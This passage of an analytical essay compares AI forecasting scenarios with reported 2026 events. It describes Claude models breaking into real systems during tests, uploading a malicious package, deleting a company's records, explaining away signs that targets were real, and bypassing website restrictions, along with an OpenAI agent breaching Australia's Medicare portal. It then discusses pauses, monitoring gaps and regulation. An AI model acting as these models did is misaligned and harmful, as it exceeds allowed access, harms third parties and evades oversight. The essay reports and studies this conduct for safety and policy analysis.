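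In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and deleted some of the company's records. In the third, an internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped once it recognised they were real. In the fourth, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

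The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, because its first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a batch of tests with internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The staff of Clymer's OpenMind skim at most 1% of their model's experiments. Anthropic's experience suggests that this weakness is realistic, since the evidence was in its own records and nobody had looked at it.

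Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to operational failures, because Claude's written reasoning had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. By September it thought it should not have relied so heavily on the model's stated beliefs. It had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, each time making it clearer that the surroundings were real. If the model had attacked only because it believed it was in a simulation, this should have made it stop. Instead, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that it should stop.

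The button experiments in Kokotajlo's forecast persuade nobody because researchers contrived them. Unlike those experiments, these break-ins were not staged, and the follow-up experiment could have cleared the model. A sceptic can still point out that Anthropic had told the models to hack something and had switched off their usual cyber safeguards. Those conditions explain why the models were hacking, but not why Mythos 5 continued despite growing evidence that the victims were real.

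In response to the incidents, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began, according to its first report, of 30 July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused some training and moved teams to other work until they met certain security criteria. By the definition used here, the break-ins were a trigger, and the pause applied to internal development. The slowdown was only partial, though. Axios noted that OpenAI was taking similar measures and that neither company was stopping.

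The criteria for letting the teams return slightly improve on "Diplomacy", in which governments still have no agreed test for ending a halt in 2029. But Anthropic both wrote the criteria and judged whether the teams had met them. It has given the evaluator METR wide access to staff and transcripts for an independent investigation of the incidents, which is a closer look than OpenMind ever gives outsiders.

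*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) describes further cases that Anthropic disclosed in October. Claude had submitted real forms on websites and worked around restrictions, both in tests and in the company's own use. In response, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders but does little to slow development, and it may make the tests less informative. Mythos 5 misjudged, or claimed to misjudge, whether its surroundings were real, and a test that always runs in a simulation can't fully show what a model would do outside one.

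Anthropic's figures on newer models resemble the chart that A relies on in Karnofsky's story. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In a separate test with programming tasks, Mythos 5 probed the limits of its test environment in about 60% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 almost never did. B would ask whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognising a test, a difficulty Anthropic raises itself. In the simulated exercise, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

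However, Anthropic has better evidence than A. Extra alignment training reduced biased reasoning on tests that the company had kept out of training, so the improvement extends beyond the cases it already knew about. Its researchers also simulated the Hugging Face break-in and found that none of the current models they tested carried it out. An older model that they had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its scoring carried it out in 38% of runs. This suggests a cause that developers can address. But Anthropic found no single root cause for the behaviour of Mythos 5, and its audits before release had not indicated misalignment this severe. A company in that position can't easily tell when a slowdown has achieved its purpose.

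"Diplomacy" most closely resembles these incidents. Its 2026 papers are a cautious developer's reports about its own models, like Anthropic's assessment, and Nova's escape in 2027 has real victims, as these incidents did. The Rogue Replication Timeline resembles them much less, because each Claude model was working alone on its assigned task, and Anthropic found no goals beyond that task and no attempt to hide what the model had done.

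### An OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

On 24 September 2026, Australians learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a website of Medicare, their public health insurance system. The portal held aggregate data about health spending, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said nobody believed at that stage that the agent had accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

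The harm was therefore small, and much of the anger was about the delay. Coker dates the breach to June, while AsiaOne reports that Albanese dated it to 18 July. OpenAI told the government in September, about two months or more after the breach. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. Three other government systems may also have been affected. Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that there were also delays and worries within the Australian government.

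In two months, a better model can replace the one involved in a breach, as happens repeatedly in Karnofsky's story. When Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos 5 in September, the company already had two newer models to compare it with. A government that first hears about a breach in September may be debating a model that the company no longer considers its best.

The angriest people also had little power over OpenAI's research. After Nova's escape, the president asks American companies, which are subject to American law, to pause deployments. Albanese could embarrass OpenAI and regulate how it operates in Australia, but he couldn't order an American company to delay a training run. Canada is in the same position in CIGI's scenarios. The breach gave Australia a reason to demand prompt reporting and stricter rules, which wouldn't necessarily slow the development of the next model.

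In Clymer's story, news of an AI agent hacking a rival company changes no policy. Clymer seems to have been too pessimistic about the political reaction, because a head of government took the real case to the United Nations. He was more accurate about development, which continued.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month.

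Coxon's warning was mostly general, the kind that Clymer expected many people to dismiss. Yet it got a lot of attention, perhaps partly because people could read about the specific incidents elsewhere. Anthropic published its assessment of the break-ins in the same month, and the Medicare breach became public. Anthropic had disclosed what a whistleblower might otherwise have leaked, so Coxon could concentrate on what the disclosures meant.

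All this happened within weeks, so it is hard to say how much attention the resignation would have attracted in a quieter month. The resignation did not lead to anything like the Oversight Committee that the White House sets up in *AI 2027*.

It did become part of a wider campaign. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's San Francisco headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading. Coxon spoke to the protesters, who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company in the preceding months.

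The protest was much smaller than the 10,000-person protest in Washington in Clymer's scenario or the crowds of more than 50,000 in Ånestrand's timeline. But its demand for a ban on recursive self-improvement was better aimed than that of Clymer's protesters, who are angry about jobs, because the ban would apply to work inside Anthropic. The protesters may also have mattered more to Anthropic than a group that size usually would, because the company recruits from the community that was turning against it.

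### A delay without an incident

Eleven days after the protest, Amodei announced the delay of at least six weeks in Anthropic's pretraining, from November to January. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. He adds that neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred prompted the delay.

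None of the scenarios contains quite this event. In "Diplomacy", EthosAI reaches the limits of its safety framework, but it then asks governments to impose a halt. CFG considered the case of a company that has to pause under its own safety policy, but left it out of its core list of factors. Anthropic's case differs from that too, because the company raised its standard and then found that it did not meet the new one. The closest match is probably Plan C from *AI 2040*, in which the United States gives up some of its lead to work on safety, as Anthropic was now doing on a small scale.

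Leaving such a delay out of the scenarios was reasonable. The companies in them fear losing the race, and Amodei calls six weeks very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about a third of OpenMind's four-month lead. Anthropic accepted such a delay, and its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence of what investors think about safety, but the rise doesn't fit the assumption that they will punish any company that slows down.

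Amodei's denial rules out an incident as the cause, but evidence may still have played a part. In early November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If METR is right, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. That same month, Paul Christiano, whose story of gradual failure contains no slowdown, called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. He thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

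Findings about cryptography may also have influenced the delay. Nolan reports that rumours circulated in the days before the announcement that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Such a discovery would give a company a strong reason to guard its models more closely, though it isn't an incident. Amodei gives the security of the model's weights as one of his two main reasons, but he doesn't attribute the delay to any particular discovery.

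The summer's break-ins may also have contributed, since Anthropic's assessment cites the difficulty of predicting such behaviour as one reason to support a slower pace. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that pressure on the industry had grown after models appeared to evade human instructions, and that Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. That money must have made a delay easier to afford. The slowdown is best described as a response to evidence that had built up over months rather than to a single event. Stories tend to leave out this kind of cause because a plot needs a particular day on which people change their minds.

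### How much time the delay buys

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project used its model to estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or roughly 5 to 7% of its length. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and a training run that starts in January can presumably use whatever the researchers learn before then, so the company recovers much of the lost time.

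Another measure Amodei proposes could achieve more. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to develop the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. This would restrict internal use, which the release bans in "Diplomacy" and in Clymer's story do not. Lifland estimated the measure's effect on the automation of work, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates its effect on the arrival of superintelligence.

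| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | about 2 weeks | about 2 months (60 to 90 days' wait) |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days' wait) |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

A wait has more effect than a single postponement because it applies again to each new model. Lifland's figures for the 14-day wait assume the company keeps to it throughout rapid progress, whereas Anthropic has so far called it an experiment. Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation. They find the delay is limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had hoped a slower pace might add a year or two, and 126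 days is about a third of a year.

These estimates measure only time. In the two endings of "Diplomacy", what people do with that time matters at least as much. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post considered these moves costly too. The moves may well do more for safety than the postponement does, and they probably slow the development of new models a little further. Nolan adds that Anthropic could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

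Whether this is enough depends on how long the safety work takes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the right choices can make the risks very small. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build AI first and because AI has great benefits. He writes that his company would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely.

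Lifland replies that reducing the risk that far would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter, so he thinks the United States needs an international agreement. He would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If negotiation failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

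Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has a more basic objection. He accepts that careless developers make the risks much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he thinks Amodei asserts, with little argument, that careful work and moderate caution will be enough for much more powerful AI.

Amodei's promise to stop is a purely evidence-driven trigger, but like A, it leaves the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop. Anthropic's higher standard for the next model is somewhat closer to B, since the company now has to satisfy itself before it starts training. The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research, which would slow them down regardless of what their safety tests found.

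### Bills in Congress and a hotline to China

As of 4 December 2026, three major proposals to regulate advanced AI were before the US Congress, and none had become law. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act, the draft SAFE AI Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, whose revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models.

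Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act wouldn't have prevented Claude's break-ins, because it covers release. The break-ins happened in tests that Anthropic runs before release, and one of the models involved was for internal research only. The SAFE AI Act addresses such incidents better, because its evaluators would test models before internal use. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, such as the organisations that Claude broke into.

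Government testing carries the same danger. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Evaluators have to give a model some freedom to get realistic results, so a law that requires more testing should also specify how they must contain the model.

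Amodei supports much of what the bills contain. He wants mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. He also thinks the government should be able to block training and internal use as well as release. Mowshowitz approves of Amodei's view that states should remain free to pass stricter laws. Karnofsky's B never gets to use a developer's public support for binding rules as evidence.

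The White House has taken some steps without Congress. Amodei credits it with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and with an accord that recommends putting independent evaluators into AI companies. In "Diplomacy", the two presidents get a hotline only after Nova escapes and frightens everyone. The real hotline followed much milder incidents, which suggests that governments sometimes prepare for a crisis before one happens, although a hotline only helps them communicate.

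The bills' biggest problem may be that they would take effect too late. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would start in July 2028. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can fully replace human AI researchers to arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development by a substantial amount.
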